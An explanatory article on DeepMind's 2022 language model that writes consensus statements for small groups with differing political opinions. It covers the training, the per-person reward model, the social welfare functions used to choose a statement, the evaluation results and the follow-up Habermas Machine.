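# DeepMind's language model for finding agreement among people with diverse preferences

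## The problem of differing preferences and the data collected from groups

A language model is a program that predicts which words come next in a text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, trained one to read what a handful of people have written about a political question and produce a consensus statement, a short text meant to win the agreement of everyone in the group. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick et al., 2022) describes the system and its tests on groups of volunteers in the United Kingdom. One model writes several candidate statements, and a second predicts how far each member would agree with each candidate. The system then chooses which candidate to show using a social welfare function, a formula from economics that combines individuals' satisfaction into one number for the group.

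The work belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Most alignment methods of the time were of little use when people wanted different things.

### Training for a typical user

After its initial training, a language model can imitate text from the internet, but it does not necessarily answer questions well. By 2022 the usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to teach models to summarise Reddit posts, and the DeepMind team later borrowed much of their approach. Paid labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers used tens of thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each text a single number, higher for texts the labelers would prefer. They then adjusted the summarising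 model by trial and error so that its summaries scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method at OpenAI to many kinds of instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs at a time. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

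The reward model in this recipe rests on an equation that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. For a prompt $x$ and two possible answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. No term in the equation stands for the person who is choosing. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

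If 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour of raising taxes on the rich and 40 prefer an answer against, the reward model scores that best fit those choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hundred people with the same lukewarm view, each picking the answer in favour six times in ten, would on average produce the same gap, so the scores don't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Further training then pushes the language model towards the answer in favour, regardless of who is asking.

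In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when different people's preferences are pooled, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, each one beats the others. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Because the ranking ignores how much each group cares, poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, generalises the point by treating every preference-training objective as a collective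 decision rule, even if its designers never meant to choose one.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, they gave most comparisons to a single contractor, which hides disagreement. They warned that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target when a text affects a minority most, and thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once. They suggested that one option was to build models that take a particular group's preferences as an input.

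The harm done by assuming that people share the same preferences depends on the task. Bakker and colleagues accept the assumption for summarising an article, because the article settles what is true. But even on everyday requests, people differ more than the standard method allows. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two widely used datasets and found real disagreement in 39% of the comparisons in one and 24% in the other. Length, complexity and vague prompts contributed to most of it. Reward models trained on these data still predicted a clear winner in those comparisons, much as they did where everyone agreed. This does little harm if a chatbot merely settles on a middling length for its answers, but a system that averages away disagreement about taxing the rich takes a side on the question people are disputing.

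### Agreement as the goal

Bakker and colleagues therefore asked how a machine might help people with different views find something they could all endorse, rather than looking for the answer a typical person would like best.

One test question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the 30 mph limits and enforce them better. Another wanted lower limits for cleaner air, less fuel use and fewer deaths. A third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions around schools. The model wrote, in the first person plural, that current limits were appropriate, that they needed stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, and that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. Its statement included some of the second participant's reasons but didn't call for lower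 limits.

A consensus statement takes a position on the group's behalf, and it can be tested only by whether the members accept it. A summary of those three opinions would instead report that they conflict, and any reader could check it against the originals. Earlier research on summarising opinions, mostly reviews of products and restaurants, had outside judges rate the results. DeepMind asked the people who wrote the opinions to rate the consensus statements.

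The researchers did not set out to persuade people. They gave the model no position to defend, and it worked from what the group had written. But training favoured statements that people agreed with, and a statement that changed someone's mind would earn the same rating as one that reflected what the person already believed. Participants rated their own position on each issue only once, so the data offer little way to tell the two apart. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in their experiments with the successor system, the Habermas Machine, by asking participants for their positions both before and after deliberation.

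### Making 2,922 questions

The team wrote 152 questions by hand about current British debates and used Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to generate the rest. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* gives examples of the handwritten questions, such as whether to stop MPs from having second jobs, cut the subsidy to the BBC or ban short-haul flights within the UK. For each new question, the researchers showed Chinchilla ten randomly chosen handwritten questions and had it generate another. They kept the result if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and was not already on the list. They stopped at 3,500 and left the handwritten questions out of the final set.

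Researchers then read all 3,500 questions and removed 578, about one in six. Some of these made no sense, relied on technical jargon or presupposed something false. Others proposed violence or concerned decisions for other countries to make. The team also removed questions too narrow or too broad to produce reasonable disagreement, and any that seemed likely to prompt extremist or discriminatory views, especially where discussion might concern legally protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion, disability, sex or age.

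That last criterion protects participants from harm, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. Many societies find it hardest to agree about religion and national origin, and the check would probably have excluded one of the team's own seed questions, on whether to adopt blasphemy laws. The remaining questions are mostly yes-or-no questions about domestic policy, on topics such as plastic bags, private prisons, cigarettes and compulsory vaccination. People disagree about these topics, but success on them is weak evidence that the model could help in conflicts over identity or faith.

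The 2,922 remaining questions included many near-duplicates. A model trained on a question about taxing junk food could easily handle a test question about taxing sugar, so the team held back whole topics as well as single questions. They removed stock phrases such as "should we" and "the UK", converted each question into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the questions into 125 topics. Fourteen topics, containing 302 questions, were kept out of training as a test set. The team compared 1,000 random splits and chose the one in which the test topics were about as spread out as the rest. Of the other 2,620 questions, 2,320 were used for training and 300 formed a second test set of new questions on familiar topics.

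### One round, from opinion to rating

Participants joined through an online crowdsourcing platform. They read the instructions and took a short comprehension test, though nobody was excluded for failing it. Each person then waited in a virtual lobby until a group of four or five had formed. Sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour and covered four questions.

Each round began with the position statement, which is the question turned into a claim: "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Participants rated how far they agreed with it. This gave the researchers a baseline, and later allowed them to pick out the rounds, about half in the main evaluation, on which a group was actually split. (One passage of the appendix places this rating after the writing stage. Either way it came before anyone had seen a candidate.)

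The participants, who never spoke to one another, then had five minutes to write their own view in 10 to 200 words. They were encouraged to write at least three sentences and give reasons. They were told not to look anything up, and the text box blocked pasting. If someone ran out of time, the group moved on and the model worked without that person's opinion.

Participants then waited between 20 seconds and two minutes while the system produced its candidates. In the training sessions, each group received six per question. The model had written some of these from only three or four of the five opinions, and nobody told the group whose views the model had left out.

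Participants saw the candidate statements one at a time, beneath the question and their own opinion. They rated each statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and one for quality ("terrible" to "excellent"). The instructions defined quality as clear, coherent writing that justifies its position, whether or not the reader shares that position. The distinction mattered for training because the quality ratings determined which statements the writing model would imitate, while the agreement ratings trained the reward model to predict what each person would accept. After the last candidate, participants rated the whole set again in a new order.

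A button allowed anyone to report offensive content. Participants pressed it nine times over the whole project, and each time said it was a mistake.

### The people and the filter

The study had 3,211 participants in 746 groups, with 1,524 people in training sessions and 1,687 in evaluations. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session to gather more opinions rather than learn the habits of a few repeat participants. They paid participants an average of £15 an hour, and the study cost about £46,000 in total.

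The second round of ratings served to catch people who were clicking at random. For each participant the researchers compared the two passes using Cohen's kappa, a measure of consistency that allows for luck. In its linearly weighted form it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between first and second ratings}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}}$$

Identical ratings on both passes give a kappa of 1, and ratings no more consistent than chance give 0. A two-point difference on the scale counts twice as much as a one-point difference. In the early batches, participants fell into a consistent cluster and an inconsistent one, divided at a kappa of around 0.6, which the team used as the threshold. This kept 1,028 people in the training data (67%) and 1,164 in the evaluation data (69%).

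So the results describe about two thirds of those who took part. Dropping inattentive raters is sensible, but the filter probably caught others too. Someone with no settled view on water privatisation may sincerely give a different answer ten minutes later. Because kappa compares each person with their own chance level, someone who rates nearly everything "somewhat agree" or "agree" can fall below the cutoff after very small changes of mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that ratings range from firm preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field lacks tools to tell them apart. Asking twice within the hour is a rough tool of that kind that most preference datasets lack. But it selects for people with settled views, who may be harder or easier to bring to agreement than the rest.

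The sample was also limited. All participants lived in the UK, had signed up to a crowdsourcing site and could write a reasoned paragraph in English in five minutes. Bakker and colleagues concede that this narrows the range of views, and suspect that their participants were similar enough to raise agreement before the model did anything. The system may also have taken on the outlook of people who join such sites. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues still drew most of their participants from a crowdsourcing platform, but added a sample that matched the UK population. The groups stayed small because Chinchilla could take in only a handful of written opinions at once.

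## How the system writes, scores and selects a statement

The system has two models, a generator that writes candidate statements and a reward model that scores them. The team trained them separately, starting each from a copy of Chinchilla.

### Training the generator

Chinchilla in its original form continues whatever text it is given, so Bakker and colleagues presented the task as an unfinished document. Their prompt describes a citizens' jury, a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public issue and report a joint view. It gives the question and then each participant's opinion on a separate line. It ends at the point where the jury has had a good debate and reached a consensus, so the natural continuation is a consensus statement. The researchers thought the reports of real citizens' juries were a good template for what they wanted. Occasionally the statements that participants read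 described what "the jury" had agreed.

The earliest version of the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Once participants had rated some of the results, the team switched to few-shot prompting and added three examples, each made up of a question, a real group's opinions and a candidate that Chinchilla had written for them. The team chose these over writing its own examples, which might have been unrepresentative. The prompt always included one example with three opinions, one with four and one with five, to prepare the model for groups of different sizes. To pick each example, the researchers took candidates with an average quality rating above neutral, ranked them by the group's welfare and drew one at random from the top ten.

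Prompting alone gave inconsistent results. In one group of five, only one person flatly opposed government subsidies for house prices, but the zero-shot model's entire statement was "No. The government should not subsidize house prices."

Bakker and colleagues next used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired output. People often write these examples, as contractors did for OpenAI, but Bakker and colleagues used statements Chinchilla had generated, because participants had already rated them and many were good enough to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that training a model to imitate human examples rewards it for reproducing even the poor ones. Filtering by rating reduces that problem, but the generator then learns only from the better part of what it could already write.

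For fine-tuning, the team kept candidates whose average quality rating was above 5, "somewhat good" on the seven-point scale. A higher cutoff left fewer but better-rated candidates. The team tried cutoffs from 4 to 6, and 5 worked best on held-out questions. The first round of data collection yielded 1,525 candidates. The model fine-tuned on these then wrote statements for new groups, which added another 2,355. For the second round of training, the researchers started again from the original Chinchilla and fine-tuned it on all 3,880.

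This is a small dataset for a model with 70 billion parameters, and training passed over it about 14 times in the first round and 10 in the second. The team shuffled the opinions before every pass, so the model rarely trained on exactly the same example twice. Shuffling also discouraged it from giving extra weight to the opinion listed first. The team stopped after two rounds because the second had brought only a modest improvement and more data would have been expensive.

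The quality filter ignored agreement ratings. High agreement often reflects the group more than the writing. If all five members already oppose private prisons, even a clumsy statement against such prisons will score well. Selecting for agreement would have favoured easy questions and safe generalities. It would also have forced the team to decide, before training, how to treat a statement that three people loved and two hated, which might pass on its average rating but fail on its lowest. The social welfare function handles that decision instead. Agreement probably still affected the quality ratings somewhat, since people tend to think better of an argument when they share its conclusion.

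### Predicting one person's agreement

The reward model takes the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate, and returns a single score. It is a copy of Chinchilla with an extra layer that produces this score instead of the next word. For a group of five, the system runs it five times on each candidate, once with each opinion.

The model represents each person by their written opinion, whereas the standard method doesn't represent individuals at all. It has no other information about them, such as their age, how they vote or how they rated the position statement. It can therefore score statements for people who weren't in its training data, in a group of any size, but a hurried or vague opinion gives it little information about the person.

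To train the reward model, the researchers converted the agreement ratings into pairs and discarded every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. For example, if a participant rated the six candidates for a question 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, eight of the 15 possible pairs would remain. The team also tried discarding only exact ties, but the stricter rule gave faster training and more accurate predictions, even on a test that included the one-point differences. A one-point difference, such as that between "agree" and "strongly agree", was apparently too noisy to be of much use in training.

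The first round of data gave 6,639 pairs and the second 3,795, for a total of 10,434. About a thousand reliable raters each rated six candidates for each of four questions, so the total is roughly a sixth of the possible pairs. Participants therefore probably rated most of the candidates for a given question within a point of one another.

For a question $q$, a person's opinion $o$, the candidate $y^+$ that this person rated higher and the candidate $y^-$ that they rated lower, training minimises the pairwise cross-entropy loss

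$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(q, o, y^+) - r_\theta(q, o, y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_\theta$ is the model's score, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters and the average runs over all the training pairs. This is the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, with the opinion added. If the model scores the two candidates equally, the loss for that pair is about 0.69. If it puts the preferred candidate two points ahead the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind the loss rises to 2.13.

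The team could instead have trained the model to predict participants' numerical ratings directly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes this kind of pairing as a design choice with inconsistent benefits. In earlier experiments on Atari games, for example, neither approach was reliably better. Pairing is attractive for opinion ratings because one person's "agree" may be another's "strongly agree", and comparing only ratings from the same person removes that difference.

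Training on comparisons discards information. Ratings of 7 and 5 from one person train the model in the same way as ratings of 3 and 1 from another, although the first person liked both statements and the second liked neither. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, adding ten to every score for one person would not change it. The scores rank candidates for each individual but have no fixed zero, which makes them awkward to combine across people.

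The pairs also explain why the researchers left some participants' opinions out of the generator's prompt during training. If every candidate drew on all five opinions, each rater might find something familiar in all six statements, and the ratings would bunch together even more. A statement written without someone's opinion is more likely to miss what that person cares about, and a low rating from them gives the reward model a useful contrast. The team had reason not to tell participants about the omissions, because they might have rated a statement lower just for leaving out their opinion. The omissions also trained the system on groups of three and four, which it had to handle whenever someone ran out of time to write.

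On test questions, the reward model picked the candidate a participant preferred more often than six simple rules did. One rule always chose the longest candidate, and the other five chose the candidate that shared the most words or phrases with the participant's opinion. The model had therefore learned something about agreement beyond matching words. The second round of training raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

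### Combining the scores

To combine the members' predicted agreement, $u_1$ to $u_n$, Bakker and colleagues used a family of social welfare functions with a single adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, which measures aversion to inequality:

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad (\alpha \ge 0 \text{ but not } 1), \qquad W_1 = \sqrt[n]{u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n}$$

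At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary mean, or utilitarian welfare. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks candidates by the product of the utilities. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest utility in the group, which is called Rawlsian welfare after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone who is dissatisfied. Each person's weight is proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. A small gain for someone with $u_i = 3$ counts as much as the same gain for someone with $u_i = 6$ when $\alpha$ is 0, twice as much when $\alpha$ is 1, and four times as much when $\alpha$ is 2.

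The method used to combine people's scores can change which statement is selected. Suppose four people would give one statement scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would each give another statement a 5. The first has the higher mean (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (5 against about 4.3) and the higher minimum (5 against 1).

The family dates back to the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on measuring inequality, and there is a principled case for using it. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, list six conditions that one might expect of a welfare function:

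- If one person gains and nobody loses, welfare rises.
- Everyone counts the same.
- Welfare changes smoothly as utilities change.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the ranking of options alone.
- People who are equally well off under two options have no influence on the choice between them.
- Other things being equal, a more equal distribution is better.

Any function that meets all six conditions ranks options the same way as some member of this family with a finite $\alpha$. The Rawlsian minimum narrowly fails the first condition, because a gain for anyone other than the worst-off person leaves it unchanged.

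The formula also requires positive utilities, but raw reward scores can be negative. In a talk about the work, Bakker showed them on a scale from −10 to 10. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, note that Nash welfare needs non-negative utilities. Otherwise, the negative scores of two unhappy members would multiply to a positive number. A system that uses the product must first convert the scores to positive numbers, and the conversion can change which statement wins. The mean needs no such conversion, and the paper's main system, SFT-Utilitarian, uses it.

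### Choosing among sixteen candidates

When a group has finished writing, SFT-Utilitarian works through four steps while the participants wait:

1. The fine-tuned generator writes 16 candidates. It draws each next word at random from the likeliest options, those that together make up 80% of the probability, so repeated runs give different texts. The system also shuffles the opinions each time, for variety and to keep their order from mattering.
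2. The reward model scores every candidate once for each member, which makes 80 scores for a group of five.
3. The welfare function combines each candidate's scores into one number, here the mean.
4. The system shows the group the candidate with the highest number.

This procedure is called reranking. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, would adjust the generator itself until its statements scored well. If the target were a welfare function, this would build one value of $\alpha$ into the model's parameters, and giving more weight to dissatisfied members would require retraining. Reranking uses $\alpha$ only in the third step, so changing it only requires a new calculation from scores the system already has. During data collection, the researchers varied $\alpha$ at random when they selected candidates for participants to rate, so that the training data would cover the whole range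 of welfare functions. Reranking takes extra computation for each group because the system writes 15 statements that it never shows to anyone.

Later systems kept this separation. The Habermas Machine converts the predicted scores into a ranking for each person and then holds a simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call the aggregation step a "transparent lever" because its designers can adjust the weight given to minority views and outsiders can see which rule they chose. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also uses personalised reward models to choose among candidate responses, and compares several voting rules for doing so.

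### A worked example: smoking at home

The appendix to the 2022 paper gives the opinions of four people on whether to ban smoking in the home. The first thought a ban impossible to police and preferred to discourage smoking, especially near children. The second said the government had no business in people's homes, though a ban in public spaces was fine. The third wanted smoking banned everywhere because of the burden on health services. The fourth would ban it around children but considered a ban in private homes an affront to democracy.

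Each of four versions of the system wrote a statement:

- SFT-Utilitarian wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home, a private space where people should make their own decisions.
- SFT-Base, the same fine-tuned generator sampled once with no reranking, proposed a ban in homes where children are present.
- The few-shot model supported a ban and gave four reasons.
- The zero-shot model called smoking a bad habit but opposed a ban.

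The participants' own agreement ratings can replace predicted scores to show how the welfare functions work. In practice, the system would compare 16 candidate statements from one generator.

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Utilitarian | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.21 | 3 |
| SFT-Base | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.72 | 2 |
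| Few-shot | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.22 | 2 |
| Zero-shot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.41 | 3 |

The mean and the geometric mean both select the SFT-Utilitarian statement by a wide margin. The minimum ties it with the zero-shot statement at 3, even though three of the four people rated the SFT-Utilitarian statement higher. The minimum fails the first condition here because it does not reflect how much better off those three are. A common remedy is to break ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, which here would favour the SFT-Utilitarian statement by 5 to 3.

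Whichever function one uses, the chosen statement reflects the view of the three participants who opposed a ban, and the third of the four participants still disagrees with it. That participant clearly liked only the few-shot statement, which the other three rejected.

Some of the ratings are hard to explain from the written opinions. The zero-shot statement opposed a ban, but the three people who opposed a ban somewhat disagreed with it, and the person who wanted smoking banned everywhere somewhat agreed. Perhaps they were reacting to its wording, or to the claim that a jury had agreed on something. A reward model given only their opinions would probably have predicted the reverse.

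The example also shows that reranking can only choose from what the generator has written. Two of the four people were particularly worried about children, but the winning statement doesn't mention children. A sentence urging parents not to smoke near their children might have pleased everyone, but no welfare function can add it. The scoring also doesn't require a statement to combine people's views. For the group that considered house prices, SFT-Utilitarian opened with "We believe" and then repeated one participant's opinion almost word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle."

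Blair and Larson object to this arrangement more generally. They argue that if fairness enters only when the system chooses among finished statements, the language model controls which parts of people's opinions are included. They propose representing each participant with a separate language model that estimates how likely that person would be to choose each next word. The system then searches for the sequence of words that does best for the least satisfied participant. In their experiments, this produced statements that fitted the worst-off simulated participant better than those of several other methods, including the Habermas Machine. The search also requires much more computation than reranking, because it has to evaluate possible next words for every participant as it writes, whereas reranking scores only complete statements.

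## What participants thought of the statements

The main test compared SFT-Utilitarian with the three simpler versions from the smoking example: SFT-Base, the few-shot model and the zero-shot model. Each of the four wrote two statements per question, and participants rated all eight. Bakker and colleagues ran the test on familiar topics with 530 people in groups of five, and on the held-out topics with 267 people in groups of four.

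### Against simpler versions of the system

For every group and question, the researchers averaged the members' agreement ratings for each version's two statements. The version with the higher average won, and the researchers excluded ties. SFT-Utilitarian won more than 70% of these comparisons with the two prompted models, and did about as well on held-out topics as on topics covered in training. It also won when the researchers compared each group's lowest rating, so the higher averages did not come with lower agreement from the strongest dissenter.

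SFT-Utilitarian's lead over SFT-Base was much smaller. A win rate ignores the size of each lead, so the team also fitted a regression to the individual ratings, allowing for some people rating more generously and some questions being easier than others. The coefficient for SFT-Utilitarian over SFT-Base was 0.12 (standard error 0.047, p = 0.011). In this type of logistic model, that multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.13. If a participant had an even chance of rating an SFT-Base statement "agree" or higher, the chance for an SFT-Utilitarian statement would be about 53%. On held-out topics the coefficient was 0.26, which would raise that chance to about 56%.

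Fine-tuning made a larger difference than reranking. The coefficient for SFT-Base over the few-shot model was 0.40 on familiar topics and 0.35 on held-out ones, while adding examples to the prompt had no detectable effect. The win rate of over 70% therefore comes mostly from training the model to imitate well-rated statements. Reranking by each person's predicted agreement, the more novel part of the system, added a little more.

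Training also mattered more than size. In a separate test with 224 people, Bakker and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter system with a 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on the same data. The large system won 59.4% of the time (95% interval 52.3% to 66.7%), an advantage they describe as similar to the one over SFT-Base. The small system beat the large few-shot and zero-shot models about three times in four. It had the advantage of training on statements written by the large model, and without fine-tuning the small model performed poorly. Its zero-shot statement on house prices did not address the question, reported "a very high degree of acceptance of the government's current policies" and credited the prime minister.

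### When the group was split

The researchers called a question divisive if at least one group member took the opposite side of the position statement from the others, ignoring neutral ratings. By this definition, 50.6% of rounds on familiar topics were divisive, compared with 37.1% of rounds on held-out topics. The held-out groups had four members instead of five, so there were fewer chances for someone to dissent, which may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, groups disagreed less often on the held-out topics, so agreement was probably easier to find.

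For the divisive rounds, the team measured how many statements divided the group less than the position statement had, and how often a version produced a statement that everyone at least "somewhat" agreed with. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Version | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds with a unanimously supported statement |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Utilitarian | 65.6% (61.9–69.3) | 40.8% (35.4–46.2) |
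| SFT-Base | 58.8% (54.9–62.6) | 31.9% (26.8–36.9) |
| Few-shot | 53.1% (49.4–57.2) | 31.6% (26.4–36.6) |
| Zero-shot | 54.6% (50.8–58.4) | 33.8% (28.7–39.2) |

Reranking looks more useful for unanimity than it did in the regression. SFT-Base, which was fine-tuned without reranking, did no better than the zero-shot model, and adding reranking raised the rate of unanimity by about nine percentage points. That makes sense if fine-tuning improves the average statement but gives the model no particular means of avoiding statements that at least one participant disagrees with.

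The table also shows that the zero-shot model, given a simple prompt and no training on the task, won unanimous support in a third of divisive rounds, seven points below the full system's 40.8%. A paragraph with a reason and a qualification or two gives people more to agree with than a bare claim such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads," which invites them to take sides.

The standard for unanimity was also fairly low. A four-to-one split counted as divisive, so a statement sometimes had to win over only one person while keeping the other four. "Somewhat agree" was enough to count as support, and each version had two attempts per round. Even so, SFT-Utilitarian produced no statement that everyone supported in about 59% of the rounds where people disagreed.

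### Against the participants' own opinions

A second evaluation compared the system's statements with participants' own opinions. It used groups of four, with 189 people on familiar topics and 186 on held-out ones. Each participant rated three SFT-Utilitarian statements and the anonymous opinions of the other three members.

On familiar topics, participants rated the statements higher on average than the opinions 78% of the time (interval 75% to 80%). They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time (61% to 69%). On held-out topics, the figures were 76% and 59.5%. Participants preferred their favourite statement slightly more often on divisive questions than on others (66% against 63%), but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

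The comparison tests a simple alternative to the system, which is to circulate everyone's opinions and let people endorse the one they like best. Most participants preferred something the model had written, although on unfamiliar topics two in five preferred another participant's opinion. The result cannot show that the model is better than a person at finding agreement, because the people who wrote the opinions were answering the question for themselves and had no reason to accommodate anyone else. The model had also read the rater's own opinion, which the human writers had not. The comparison also used each person's own favourite, so four people might each have a favourite among the three statements without agreeing on which it was.

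### Leaving someone's opinion out

A model could score well by writing sensible generalities that suit almost anyone. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues used statements from the main evaluation that the system had based on only three or four of a group's five opinions. If the statements were generic, it should not have mattered whose opinion was missing.

Group members whose opinions the system had used agreed with the statement more than members it had left out, by 0.47 of a point on the seven-point scale (interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' ratings of the statement's quality differed by only 0.10, and the interval included zero.

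This is good evidence that the system responds to what particular people write, but weaker evidence that it combines their views, as the house-price example shows. The researchers picked that example at random from the divisive questions in the size test. Of the five participants, one would subsidise house prices if money was left after priorities such as the health service. Two supported subsidies for people in work, and a fourth supported subsidies for as long as wages stayed so low. The fifth thought that government interference would discourage people from working hard and saving. SFT-Utilitarian copied the opinion of one of the two who wanted subsidies for people in work, and the few-shot model copied the other's.

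Oddly, the small fine-tuned model came closer to a synthesis. Its statement included one participant's proposal for full employment and another's proposal to exclude people claiming benefits. It also included a claim that no participant had made, that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties.

A copied opinion would pass the exclusion test, because without it the system would have written something else, and the person who held that opinion would probably have agreed less with the result. Copying may be a reasonable way to maximise predicted agreement when one member has already written something that most of the others can accept, but people usually expect a mediator to combine several views. The speed-limit statement, also picked at random from the divisive questions, did combine its sources. Two examples are too few to tell how often the system copies one opinion and how often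 it combines several.

Bakker and colleagues also worried that people may have agreed with SFT-Utilitarian's statements partly because they were better written, since they received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the baselines' statements. If so, they warn, confident or authoritative writers could gain more influence over the consensus. A difference in writing quality cannot explain why included members agreed more in the exclusion test. But that test does not show why SFT-Utilitarian beat the other versions, because agreement and quality rose together in that comparison.

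### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues added the missing comparison with people who were trying to find agreement. They tested the Habermas Machine against human mediators as part of a set of experiments with 5,734 participants in total. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly assigned one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a generous bonus for each one that their group preferred. The other five members then compared the mediator's statement with the machine's.

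Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, and this difference remained after the researchers controlled for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

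This is a real but modest advantage over amateurs. The mediators were ordinary participants with some instruction, so the experiment does not show how a professional would have done. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, also reports that the human mediators were about as good as the machine at increasing agreement within the group. The difference in speed was clearer, as the machine needed seconds and the mediators several minutes.

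The full procedure has a second stage, which the mediator test left out. In the first stage, participants write their opinions, then rate and rank several group statements. In the second, each person privately criticises the winning statement, and the system uses the critiques to write a new set. Participants rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. In three cohorts totalling 1,692 people, they chose the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time.

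People might favour a text simply because they have worked on it. To test this, the team gave another 245 participants two kinds of statement after the critique stage, one written with their critiques and one without. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference. The 2022 system had no critique stage, and a participant who disliked its statement could only give it a low rating.

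### Whether people changed their minds

In the first of the three Habermas Machine cohorts, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 22.8% before deliberation to 38.6% after it. The 38.6% is not comparable with the 40.8% from 2022, because the earlier figure covers only divided groups and measures acceptance of a particular text rather than agreement on the underlying question.

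Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had stayed the same in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view, so people can evidently prefer a group statement to what they wrote themselves without changing sides.

A further 372 participants rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups were no closer together afterwards. Reading other people's views therefore does not by itself explain the convergence. This control does not show how the machine compares with conversation, because its participants never talked.

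The movement towards agreement favoured the larger side. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. To see whether the statements themselves were tilted, the team converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and placed it on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then modelled a statement's place on the line, $s$, as a weighted average of the minority's and majority's places:

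$$s = w\,s_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{majority}}$$

The weight $w$ was 0.29 for the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share. The measure is rough because a person's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. It also describes only the text, and people can move towards the majority even when the text leans towards the minority.

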